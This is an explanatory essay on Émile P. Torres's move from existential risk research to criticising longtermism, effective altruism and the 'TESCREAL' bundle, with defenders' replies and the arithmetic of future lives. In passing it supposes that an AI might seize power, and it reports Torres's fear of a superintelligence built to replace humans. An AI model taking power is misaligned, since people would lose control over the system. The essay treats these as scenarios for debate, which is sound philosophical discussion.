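# Émile P. Torres's critique of existential risk studies, longtermism and "TESCREAL"

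## From existential risk researcher to critic

Émile P. Torres is an American philosopher and historian of ideas who writes about human extinction and the people who study how to prevent it. Torres uses they/them pronouns and published as Phil Torres until about 2022. For about ten years they worked in existential risk studies, a small academic field concerned with catastrophes that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Since 2021 they have been one of the field's harshest public critics. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies that both believe drive the race to build advanced AI.

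### The ideas Torres once shared

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper, defining it as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (2024), a history of the field by Torres and the Cambridge researcher SJ Beard, dates the field's beginning to that paper. Scientists had worried about extinction since the first nuclear weapons, and Bostrom added futures in which people survive but never achieve what they could have. An asteroid that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a collapse after which the survivors never recovered science or industry. A world war that killed tens of millions would not be one if civilization recovered. Bostrom called such disasters "mere ripples on the surface of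 the great sea of life".

What counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what "potential" means. For Bostrom it included becoming posthuman. His 2002 classification has a category, "crunches", for futures in which human life continues but never develops into posthumanity. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, also defined existential catastrophe in terms of potential, but he defined potential more loosely. In *The Precipice* (2020), an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which consists of all the futures still open to us, whichever of them people eventually choose.

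Beard and Torres trace the importance Bostrom gives to lost potential partly to total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the sum of wellbeing. On this view, a world of 20 billion happy people is twice as good as a world of 10 billion equally happy ones, so adding happy people does good. Other utilitarians disagree. Jan Narveson wrote that they favor "making people happy" but are "neutral about making happy people".

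In a 2003 paper, Bostrom supposed that our supercluster of galaxies holds 10<sup>13</sup> stars and that each could support about 10<sup>10</sup> people, which gives 10<sup>23</sup> people per century. He estimated that the figure would be 10<sup>38</sup> if our descendants turned planets into computers and ran simulated minds on them. Anyone who accepts both the total view and these estimates will conclude that almost all the value at stake in human affairs lies in the future.

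Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Its usual starting point is Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Most people would ruin a good suit to save the child, and Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so they should also give up luxuries to save children abroad. In *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, a 2023 interview with *Current Affairs* editor Nathan J. Robinson, Torres explained that people who decide to give must then compare charities, and that the early effective altruists calculated that anti-malarial bed nets did more good per dollar than disaster relief.

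Longtermism, the view that making the distant future go better should be one of our main moral concerns today, extends the argument from distance in space to distance in time. For example, Torres told Robinson that even if fossil fuels were phased out this century, the effects of carbon dioxide would last perhaps 10,000 years. A longtermist takes into account the people who will live through those effects.

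Strong longtermism makes the bolder claim that effects on the far future are the most important consideration in our most important choices. Torres illustrated the reasoning with the 1.3 billion people now in multidimensional poverty and Bostrom's later estimate that the future could hold as many as 10<sup>58</sup> people. A project with one chance in 10<sup>40</sup> of securing that future would have an expected yield of 10<sup>18</sup> lives, more than 700 million for every person now in poverty. This calculation explains why people who accept the premises turn from bed nets to preventing extinction, though few longtermists would stake money on a chance that small.

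A few institutions supported work on these ideas. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. Ord and William MacAskill, both at Oxford, started effective altruism's first organizations, including Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) opened at Cambridge in 2012, and some researchers there were more interested in climate, food and other global systems than in posthuman futures. Torres put the funds committed to effective altruism at $46.1 billion before November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and part of that money was lost.

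### A decade inside the field

Torres at first opposed transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits. Around 2006 they read *The Singularity Is Near* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that accelerating technology would transform human life beyond recognition. Torres recalls in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026) that the book at first horrified them. Kurzweil had written in an earlier work that a planet at Earth's stage had a "better than even chance" of surviving, and Torres thought so large a danger was a reason not to build the technologies at all.

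Torres changed their mind because they came to accept Kurzweil's claim that the new technologies were inevitable. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, they told the writer R.U. Sirius (2023) that if nobody can stop these technologies, opposition is pointless, and the best course is to join the transhumanists and help the project go well. Ten years after first reading Kurzweil, Torres worked as a research assistant on his sequel. Torres now rejects the premise of inevitability. Their conversion had depended heavily on it, so it is not surprising that their original objection returned.

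In *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), Torres says they were an active member of the movement from 2009 to 2019, and cites a 2023 survey that ranked them sixth by number of publications on existential risk. Torres's *The End* (2016) compared religious and secular beliefs about the end of the world and examined the threats from nuclear weapons, engineered organisms, nanotechnology and AI. *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing* (2017) was an introduction to the whole subject, and a reviewer in *Futures* welcomed it as "current and timely".

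The 2017 book also developed Torres's main contribution to the field, the idea of "agential risk", which is the danger from people who would use destructive technology. Researchers had mostly sorted risks by their causes, such as asteroids, pandemics or AI. Torres argued that for a weapon, they must also ask who would want to use it. Gene editing may slow aging, but it may also let someone build a pathogen worse than any in nature. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million would release such a pathogen. A thousand specialists able to make it would probably include no such person, but a hundred million people able to make it would include about ten. The danger therefore grows as the technology spreads, even if people become no more malicious. The idea extended the field's program rather than challenging it, since Bostrom had already co-edited a volume with a section on hostile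 acts.

In a more contentious 2018 paper in *Futures*, Torres argued that space colonization could make annihilation more likely. Bostrom had proposed a rule of thumb for altruists called "maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. Space colonization looks like an obvious way to follow this rule, because a species on many planets is harder to destroy. Torres also summarized the case against it for the magazine *Nautilus*.

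The argument starts from the premise that populations on different worlds would diverge through natural selection and, much faster, through their own technology, until they were separate species with separate cultures and perhaps no common language. Some might doubt that the others were conscious. Such species would have little reason to trust each other, and each would arm itself for defense. Its neighbors could not tell defense from preparation for attack, so they would arm as well. Scholars of international relations call this spiral the security dilemma, and it can lead to war between parties who all want peace.

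On Earth, states limit violence within their borders by holding a monopoly of force, the solution of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Torres thought that distance made this impossible in space. The planet Gliese 581 d is about 20 light-years away, so a call for help sent from there in 2018 would reach Earth around 2038, and a ship traveling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 more years to arrive. Torres thought deterrence would fail too, because with very many armed species in range, a victim often could not tell whom to retaliate against. Each species would then have a motive to strike first. Torres concluded in the paper that every second of delay in colonizing space "should be seen as immensely desirable".

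One weakness in Torres's case is that the distances that defeat a cosmic police force would also slow an invading fleet. Torres's reply relies on speculative weapons, including a particle accelerator that a suicidal cult might use to destroy the universe. Cirkovic (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, granted that strategists should weigh the danger of vast future suffering, but found the Hobbesian picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive". He worried more that readers would take it seriously and delay human flourishing in space. Both sides wanted a good long future for humanity but disagreed about whether space would provide one. Torres had not yet questioned whether creating enormous numbers of happy people was a worthwhile goal.

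Beard and Torres (2020) come closer to that question in *Ripples on the great sea of life*, the original version of their history of the field. They offered it partly to help colleagues who wanted a more critical understanding of their own work. They criticize Bostrom's generation bluntly in places, writing that if the aim is to subjugate nature and create some 10<sup>46</sup> future people, most people will probably "conclude that the field is absurd". But they add that unpopular values do not necessarily make the field's claims untrue. They object that such values kept researchers fixed on a few technological risks and cut them off from possible allies.

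### The break

By then Torres's own view had moved further. In 2019 they spent time at CSER, where a colleague told them that "Effective Altruism is the devil". In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) remembers disagreeing strongly at first, then more or less agreeing within a few months. The anecdote dates the change but includes no argument for it. It also suggests that there was hostility to effective altruism inside the field's institutions before Torres shared it.

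An older argument about climate change suggests one of the reasons. Torres told Sirius that, many years before, they had argued with colleagues who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive and solve the problem. Torres asked how anyone would build AGI in a world that was falling apart. These recollections date from 2023 and later and are colored by what Torres had come to believe. The phrase "TESCREAL movement" for the circles they left also came after the events. Torres's publications nevertheless fit the account well, moving from a factual dispute in 2018 to doubts about the field's values in 2020 and open opposition in 2021.

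Torres's opposition began with a short self-published book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?*, whose title quotes Bostrom's phrase critically. Torres brought the charge that longtermism is a dangerous ideology to general readers in two magazine essays the same year, in *Current Affairs* in July and *Aeon* in October. Torres had started a doctorate at Leibniz University Hannover in 2020, and the thesis became *Human Extinction* (2023), a history of how people have thought about our disappearance and whether it would be wrong. The acronym TESCREAL also dates from 2023, according to Torres's profile page at Data & Society, a research institute with which Torres is affiliated. Gebru and Torres set out the idea at length in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024.

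Torres's work has since become more like a campaign. Torres writes a newsletter, *Realtime Techpocalypse*, and in a November 2026 post set out what journalists should know about these ideas before covering AI. In *Humor and Dread* (October 2026), Torres announced that they were in talks with about 15 academics and activists to found an "anti-TESCREAL institute" and had a small amount of money for it. The institute might publish Torres's book on the movement, which Torres finished in the spring but Bloomsbury cannot publish until spring 2028. As of November 9, the institute still had no name or website. Torres hoped some of the young progressives newly elected to Congress would listen to it.

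### What Torres gave up and what they kept

Torres's main change was in how they value the future. Talking to Robinson, they rejected the idea that it would be a moral catastrophe if possible people were never born, and the picture of people as containers that we should multiply and fill with wellbeing. They also stopped treating Bostrom's term "existential risk" as neutral, and now explain it as essentially any event that would stop us from establishing "a cosmic posthuman utopia". This is Torres's interpretation, not Bostrom's wording. Bostrom's category of crunches gives it some support, but it fits Ord's version of the term poorly, since a future in which people freely chose to stay human would not be a catastrophe under that version.

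Torres still thought that future generations matter. At the end of the same interview, Robinson proposed a more modest ethic of justice between generations, in which we have duties to those who come after us and should solve the problems that the next few generations would otherwise inherit before planning for the distant future. Torres answered, "Yes, I totally agree." This is close to Narveson's position that people who will exist have claims on us, but nobody has a claim to be brought into existence.

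Torres continued to take the risk of catastrophe seriously. In 2023 Torres doubted that civilization would survive severe climate change. In November 2026 Torres warned that the AI companies could cause human extinction. Torres most feared a scenario in which the companies succeed in building a superintelligence that does what its makers want, and its makers want posthumans to replace humans.

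## The argument against longtermism

Torres made the full case against longtermism in two magazine essays in 2021. "The Dangerous Ideas of 'Longtermism' and 'Existential Risk'", in *Current Affairs*, begins with climate change and the people most exposed to it. "Against longtermism", in *Aeon*, covers the philosophy in more depth. In both, Torres objects to the belief that humanity has a vast potential whose loss would be worse than almost anything that could happen to people alive today, but not to caring about future generations or making sacrifices for them. Defenders of longtermism replied at length on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

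### Humanity's "potential"

The *Aeon* essay traces longtermism to an analogy between a single person and the human species. Torres's example is Frank Ramsey, a brilliant Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who died in 1930 at the age of 26, depriving the world of the work he would have done. Torres argues that longtermists see humanity as similarly promising, so its early extinction would waste enormous potential in addition to harming the people who died. This leads them to what Torres calls their central dogma, that "nothing matters more, ethically speaking, than fulfilling our potential".

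Longtermists do make such comparisons. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) likens humanity to "an imprudent teenager" whose choices will shape the rest of a long life. But the analogy is weak support for longtermism. Ramsey's death frustrated his plans, whereas humanity has no plans apart from those of its members, and nobody would be left to be disappointed if everyone died.

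Defenders replied that they do not need the analogy. By "potential" they mean the billions of individual people who would get to live, fall in love and listen to music if humanity survived. If everyone on Earth discovered that they were sterile, those who wanted children would suffer, but defenders see a further loss, because nobody would come afterwards to enjoy being alive. This reply avoids treating the species as a giant person, but it makes the argument depend on the claim that failing to create happy people is a loss, which Torres denies.

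Torres breaks the longtermists' idea of potential into three parts: transhumanism, expansion into space, and a moral view close to total utilitarianism. Together they lead to a future in which enormous numbers of digital posthumans live in computer simulations throughout the reachable universe. As evidence, Torres cites Bostrom, who wrote in 2012 that permanently ruling out a transformation of human nature "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe", and Ord, who wrote that keeping humanity forever as it is now "may also squander our legacy".

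Defenders pointed to the words "permanently" and "forever". Both men objected to closing off a choice, and neither passage requires anyone to become posthuman. MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in 2017, years after most of the Bostrom papers that Torres quotes, and meant it to cover any view about how best to improve the distant future. Someone who wanted a peaceful humanity to stay on Earth for a billion years could be a longtermist. *Response to Torres: The Case Against Longtermism*, a forum post about Torres's short book on the same theme, concedes that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", but argues that Ord, Greaves and MacAskill have since made the case for longtermism in ways that avoid them.

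The defenders are right that Torres conflates longtermism with one techno-utopian version of it. They are less convincing about the numbers, because the largest estimates of how many future beings are at stake come from that version. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, which includes nonbiological descendants, is at least 10<sup>24</sup> future beings. Even a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way would add 10<sup>32</sup> to the expected total. Without space settlement or digital minds, their estimate falls to 10<sup>14</sup>.

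### The arithmetic

The smallest estimate is 10<sup>14</sup> lives, based on 10 billion people per century for 10,000 centuries. Greaves and MacAskill imagine an action that lowers the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>. Multiplying the number of lives by this reduction gives 10<sup>6</sup>, so they count the action as equal in value to saving a million lives.

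Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill in front of two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other very slightly raises the chance that 10<sup>14</sup> unborn people will come to exist. If the calculation is right, Greaves and MacAskill would have to toss a coin to choose between them, and Torres hopes that readers would not. The example is a fair test of total utilitarianism, but it is less fair to Greaves and MacAskill, who assume that theory at this point for simplicity and later ask how much of their argument holds without it.

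The *Current Affairs* essay also quotes a more extreme calculation from a 2013 paper by Bostrom, and treats its figure of 10<sup>54</sup> as a number of conscious beings. In the paper, the figure is a number of subjective life-years for minds running on computers, which Bostrom converts to 10<sup>52</sup> lives of ordinary length. The error doesn't affect the argument. Bostrom gives the estimate a 1% chance of being right, which leaves 10<sup>50</sup> expected lives. Reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-20</sup>, would then be worth 10<sup>30</sup> lives. Bostrom describes this value as a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is only 10<sup>20</sup>.

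Whether these numbers matter depends on whether creating a happy person is as good as saving one. Torres objects that total utilitarianism treats people as containers for wellbeing. On that view, filling a new container is as good as keeping an old one full, so the buttons are equal. If instead wellbeing matters because it is good for somebody, then the million who die suffer a loss that people who never exist do not. Defenders reply, correctly, that utilitarians value nothing apart from the lives of conscious beings, but someone who thought of people as containers could say the same.

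Rejecting the container view weakens the case for longtermism without destroying it. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom considered a utilitarian who cares only about people who exist or will exist, and who expects nobody now alive to see the age of space colonies. For this person, sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of some six billion lives. Preventing it would be very important, but would have to compete with reducing poverty and disease.

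Greaves and MacAskill also respond by pointing to futures where humanity's successors survive in great numbers under bad rule. A dictator might use superintelligent AI to make a regime permanent, or an AI might take power. Vast numbers of beings would exist whether or not such a future were prevented, so preventing it would improve lives without adding any.

Torres has some reason to accept this second answer. Any serious climate policy changes who meets whom and therefore who is born. If we had duties only to people who would exist whatever we did, we would owe almost nothing to the victims of climate change in 2300. Torres thinks we owe them a great deal, and so must hold that the wellbeing of future people matters, whoever they turn out to be. The same view would give us reason to prevent a permanent tyranny.

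Some philosophers would reject the second button for a different reason. It improves each possible person's prospects only minutely, and these philosophers deny that any number of minute benefits can outweigh a life. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make almost no difference to any particular person, yet may have had a duty to fight. But Torres's first button offers a chance to save many identified people, and Greaves and MacAskill concede in a footnote that the recruit was not giving up such a chance.

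Another doubt is whether to act on tiny probabilities at all. Suppose you could either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but it would almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people would die. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail. But they think that theories designed to avoid such gambles have worse problems, and that the probabilities facing a whole society are not so small. They put the chance that $1 billion of well-directed spending would avert an AI catastrophe at one in 100,000 or better, whereas cyclists wear helmets against risks of one in a million. They are less sure about individual donors, for whom the chance may be one in ten billion.

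The comparison with ordinary charity depends on how large one thinks the future is. These are Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of the lives saved, or the equivalent, for each $100:

| Use of the money | 10<sup>24</sup> future beings | 10<sup>18</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-malarial bed nets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
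| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

In the last column, only AI safety beats bed nets, and it has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. If both figures were 0.001%, $100 spent on AI safety would save 0.001 lives, far fewer than the same money spent on bed nets. They call such pessimism unreasonable but acknowledge that the issue is contentious. This objection is more damaging than the two buttons because it does not require anyone to reject total utilitarianism.

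### Climate change

The *Current Affairs* essay opens with a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype who has funded much existential risk research. Tallinn said in 2020 that climate change would not be an existential risk unless it led to runaway warming. Torres thinks longtermism explains the remark. Most of the harm from warming will come in the next few centuries, which are a tiny part of the future longtermists consider. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at 1 in 1,000, against 1 in 10 for AI. Bostrom expected other influences on growth to far outweigh the economic damage, and he had already described the world wars and the Black Death as "mere ripples". Torres argues that, by this reasoning, warming could kill billions and still count as a ripple, provided that civilization recovered.

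Defenders replied that Torres had confused a question of fact with a question of values. Whether warming could end civilization for good is a matter for climate science and history, and Tallinn could be wrong about it without longtermism being to blame. At least one defender agreed with Torres that Ord's method was dubious. But denying that a disaster is existential does not mean calling it unimportant, just as distinguishing murder from genocide does not excuse murder. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* sorts dangers partly by scope and classes a genocide that annihilates a people as a "local terminal risk", a label that does not imply genocide is minor.

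Critics also accused Torres of selective quotation, with good reason. Torres quotes Bostrom's description of a recoverable collapse of civilization as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but leaves out the next sentence, in which Bostrom suggests that perhaps we should view both collapse and extinction as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Torres also quotes a sentence in which Bostrom makes lowering existential risk our first, second, third and fourth priority. That sentence begins "For standard utilitarians", and Bostrom goes on to ask what people with other views should do. His later warning against frittering away altruism on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy" is harder to excuse, because he offers it as advice.

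Even with the context restored, the disagreement about priorities remains. Torres quotes Greaves and MacAskill as saying, in an earlier version of their paper, that we can often begin by ignoring the first 100 or even 1,000 years of an action's effects. Greaves and MacAskill dropped that sentence from the June 2021 version but still maintained that, in the most important decisions, one can find the near-best options by first considering only the far future, which starts about a century from now.

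The defenders' practical argument concerns where an extra dollar does the most good. By their figures, philanthropists were giving $5 billion to $9 billion a year to climate work and governments were spending hundreds of billions, while longtermist causes received about $200 million. A person could accept this reasoning and still want governments to spend far more on the climate.

Longtermists have not settled whether their priorities should govern much more than the next dollar spent. Greaves and MacAskill are unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, by Greaves and Tarsney, argues that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view and reaches no firm conclusion about a more expansive one. Torres attacks the expansive form. But even the minimal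 form gives little reason to help the people of the Maldives if the money would do more for the far future elsewhere. To justify helping them, a longtermist must appeal to ordinary moral concern for people alive now.

### Lives in rich and poor countries

The most notorious passage Torres quotes comes from the philosopher Nick Beckstead's doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), an early defense of longtermism. Beckstead argued that what we do for the far future matters overwhelmingly. He inferred that saving a life in a rich country may be "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes an action's "proximate benefits"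 for those it directly helps from any "ripple effects" on the path that civilization takes. On this view, saving a life in a rich country may have larger ripple effects, even though the lives are equal in themselves.

Torres replies that many poor countries are poor because of colonialism and exploitation, so the argument would reward the results of past injustice. Torres adds that longtermism could therefore support white supremacy in the legal scholar Frances Lee Ansley's sense of a social system in which white people hold most of the power and resources.

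Defenders stressed that Beckstead wrote "other things being equal", a condition that does not hold in practice. Greaves and MacAskill put the cost of saving a life with bed nets at about $4,000. If saving a life in a rich country cost a hundred times as much, a donor should prefer it only if its ripple effects made it more than a hundred times as valuable. Beckstead served on the board of Giving What We Can, which at first dealt only with global poverty. His dissertation also set aside questions of justice and special obligation.

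Torres printed the qualifying phrase, so the complaint is that Torres then ignored it. The passage does little to show that longtermists would move aid from Bangladesh to Switzerland. But it is good evidence that once the far future dominates the calculation, the importance of rescuing someone depends heavily on how useful that person will be, and under present conditions the more useful person will often be the richer one. This can happen even if longtermists believe that all lives have equal worth. Beckstead's inference uses no premise about race, but a policy that followed it could still widen the inequalities that Ansley's term describes.

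### Ends and means

Torres's gravest charge is that longtermism could excuse atrocities. Torres asks whether any means would be off-limits if the goal is a paradise for 10<sup>58</sup> people. The *Current Affairs* essay notes that Bostrom has argued for keeping preemptive violence and global surveillance as options.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström devised the best-known example in 2016, and *Is existential risk a useless category?*, a discussion among effective altruists, quotes it at length. In it, the head of the CIA tells the US president that an unidentified lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. A president persuaded by Bostrom's argument might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons. Even Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of the number of future lives, 10<sup>14</sup>, seems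 to support the decision, since a one-in-a-million chance of losing them is an expected loss of 100 million lives, more than the population of Germany.

Häggström found it hard to fault Bostrom's reasoning but did not want politicians to take his conclusion literally. He is sympathetic to longtermism and resented Torres's use of the passage. Other defenders said that the president had miscalculated. They argued that a nuclear attack on Germany could start a wider war and so raise the risk of extinction, and that a spy chief's guess of one in a million is too unreliable to act on. These are strong reasons not to bomb Germany, but they do not explain what would be wrong with the attack if the calculation favored it.

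To rule out atrocities committed for the sake of the future, longtermists appeal to side constraints, moral limits on what one may do even for a good end. Greaves and MacAskill ask whether their view would justify the guillotine if the French Revolution had good long-term effects. They answer no, because prohibitions on such serious wrongs are absolute or nearly so, and because there is almost always another way to get the same benefit. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror. In his 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill also tells readers to respect constraints against harming others.

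The constraints come from ordinary morality and do not follow from longtermism. A strict total utilitarian could accept every longtermist premise and still reject all the constraints. Greaves and MacAskill's argument about what people ought to do covers only choices in which no serious constraint is at stake. It also relies on the idea that lesser moral considerations give way as the stakes rise, as they do in wartime. Someone who considers the prohibition on killing only *nearly* absolute may wonder whether it holds when 10<sup>24</sup> lives are at stake. The point about alternative routes is a generalization from history and does not apply in the rare case where no alternative exists.

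Still, adding constraints is not suspicious. People who want to end poverty or stop global warming also accept limits on what they may do, and those limits do not follow from their goals either. Torres shows why longtermism would be dangerous if held by someone who accepted no limits, but the two essays give little evidence that longtermists in general accept none.

### Does longtermism defeat itself?

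The *Aeon* essay ends by arguing that longtermism is self-defeating. Longtermists of Bostrom's kind want humanity to reach technological maturity, his term for near-maximal economic productivity and control over nature. They also agree that the greatest risks come from technologies such as engineered pathogens and AI. Torres argues that following their advice will therefore bring about the dangers they most want to avoid. Humanity would need advanced technology to outlive the Earth, but the Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years, and Torres thinks technology is "far more likely to cause our extinction" before then than to save us.

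In his 2003 paper, Bostrom argues that safety matters far more than speed. Parts of the paper do read like a call for haste, such as his calculation that every second's delay in colonizing our supercluster of galaxies loses about 10<sup>29</sup> potential lives. But he reasons that galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes almost none of that time, whereas extinction wastes all of it. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion.

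Defenders added that many longtermists would slow technology down if they could, but that they cannot do so alone and so try to influence the order in which inventions arrive. For example, they try to develop better vaccines and earlier detection of new diseases before engineered pathogens become easy to make. The claim that a general slowdown is out of reach is a political judgment and does not follow from longtermist philosophy.

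An argument in the same paper is awkward for Torres because it implies that giving up the container view can strengthen the case for developing technology quickly. Bostrom considers a utilitarian who cares about existing people but gives no weight to creating new ones. If advanced technology might stop aging, this person has a reason to hurry that the total utilitarian lacks, because people alive today will die waiting for it.

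Torres's argument works better against the goal of building an advanced technological civilization. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to develop one as an existential disaster, so on his view humanity must run the risks at some point. Suppose that the only choices were a safe future on Earth with 10<sup>14</sup> lives, and an attempt to settle the Milky Way that had a 99% chance of causing extinction and a 1% chance of producing 10<sup>36</sup> lives. The attempt would produce an expected 10<sup>34</sup> lives, so a total utilitarian who maximized expected value would choose it. That choice would not be self-defeating, because the attempt is the best available way to maximize expected value. But a person who mainly wanted humanity to survive would refuse, because the attempt would probably kill everyone.

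## The TESCREAL label and the claim of eugenic origins

In the 2021 essays Torres attacked longtermism on its own. Since 2023 they have treated it as the newest of seven related ideologies, which Torres and Gebru call the "TESCREAL bundle". The two claim that the seven ideologies belong together and, separately, that these ideologies descend from eugenics, the project of improving the human stock by influencing heredity.

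### The seven ideologies

The letters follow roughly the order in which the ideologies appeared. Most of the dates below come from the organization Globaia's digest of Gebru and Torres's paper.

| Ideology | Central idea | Beginning | Leading figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome human biological limits | 1957 (the word), late 1980s (the movement) | Julian Huxley, later Nick Bostrom |
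| Extropianism | Free individuals and markets can expand intelligence, order and lifespan without limit | 1988 | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon cause a break in history, the Singularity, after which change outruns human understanding | 1991 (the word) | Ray Kurzweil |
| Cosmism (modern) | Humans will merge with machines, spread through space and remake the universe | 2010 | Ben Goertzel |
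| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better by studying probability and their own biases | 2009 | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and reasoning should guide efforts to do the most good | 2011 | Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | Making the distant future go better should be one of our main moral concerns today | 2017 (the word) | William MacAskill |

The cosmism on this list is Goertzel's, not the Russian cosmism of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The Russian movement grew out of the work of Nikolai Fyodorov, a Moscow librarian who believed that humanity's common task was to raise the dead by scientific means. Goertzel, an AI researcher who popularized the term AGI, also hopes for immortality and travel to the stars, but mainly for uploaded minds and AI systems. "Rationalism" here means the ideas of the online community around Yudkowsky and the site LessWrong,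 not the older doctrine that reason is our main source of knowledge.

Torres coined the acronym while working on a paper that Gebru had proposed in late 2022. In June 2023, Torres explained it to general readers in the Truthdig essay *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, describing it as a way to avoid repeating seven long words. The paper was still a draft, but the *Financial Times* and the *Washington Spectator* had already used the term, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter. *First Monday* published the paper in April 2024, and Torres later wrote a 16,000-word entry on the subject for the *Oxford Research Encyclopedia*.

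Other researchers have used the term in different ways. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists it among the accusations that AI ethics researchers make against people who work on AI alignment. *Whose Safety?* (2026) accepts Gebru and Torres's history and uses it in arguing that the AI safety movement leaves out Black and marginalized people.

In a June 2023 essay, Torres first defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone with links to more than one of the seven ideologies. The second definition is much broader. Someone who buys bed nets through an effective altruist charity and reads LessWrong for advice on probability has links to two of the ideologies, but may have no interest in space, immortality or superintelligence.

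### Do the seven belong together?

Torres argues that the TESCREAL ideologies belong in a single bundle because they have common origins, overlapping communities, a shared vision of the future, and a preoccupation with intelligence that Torres traces to eugenics.

The argument from descent is the most detailed. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym*, Torres defends the label as "a term of intellectual history" and says that the other ideologies either emerged from the Extropian movement or depended on it. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, who later founded LessWrong, took part in that movement, and one of its members coined the word "singularitarian". Goertzel is a former Extropian, and Bostrom wrote to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s.

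The line of descent is much weaker for effective altruism. Torres says that effective altruism emerged out of Rationalism, but their own Truthdig primer, *Longtermism and Eugenics*, traces it to Singer's argument about the drowning child and the search for the best charities. In the primer's account, some effective altruists came across Bostrom's work only around the end of the 2000s. If the primer is right, Extropian ideas influenced one wing of effective altruism but did not give rise to the movement.

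The communities overlap, at least among their leaders. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Yudkowsky hired Goertzel at his Singularity Institute and founded the Singularity Summit conference with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. These ties are weaker evidence about ordinary members. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said, "I've never in my life met a cosmist". Torres could cite Goertzel's old job as a link to cosmism, but Habryka's remark suggests that cosmism has little place in the community today. The C in TESCREAL may not add much anyway, since Torres considers modern cosmism nearly identical to longtermism.

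Torres imagines a party in Silicon Valley to show that the seven ideologies share a vision of the future. The guests argue about whether to delay superintelligence, whether it should share human values, and whether people should upload their minds or hand the universe over to machines. But they all believe the Singularity is close and want conscious posthumans of some kind to spread through space. Torres concludes that their views are small variations on one vision.

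Ozy Brennan agrees with part of this in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, and Andreessen thinks people will die if it is delayed, but both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties believe in elections and free speech, and would find the term "liberal democracy" helpful, and Brennan thinks "TESCREAL" can help outsiders in the same way.

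Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist can come to believe that advanced AI is dangerous without wanting to become posthuman or settle other galaxies. Torres has since said that effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare are not TESCREALists. This answers the complaint about individuals but weakens the claim about the movements. If only people who hold the posthuman vision count as TESCREALists, then all TESCREALists hold it by definition, and we still do not know how common it is among effective altruists or Rationalists.

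Torres makes one claim about numbers, that "nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist", and says few use the word because people there take the idea for granted. A reader on LessWrong guessed that the figure was 5% to 10% of adults in the area and under 20% of employees at tech companies. Neither claim is based on data. A survey asking effective altruists, LessWrong readers and tech workers whether they want a posthuman species to replace ours would do more to settle this dispute than any list of connections between leaders.

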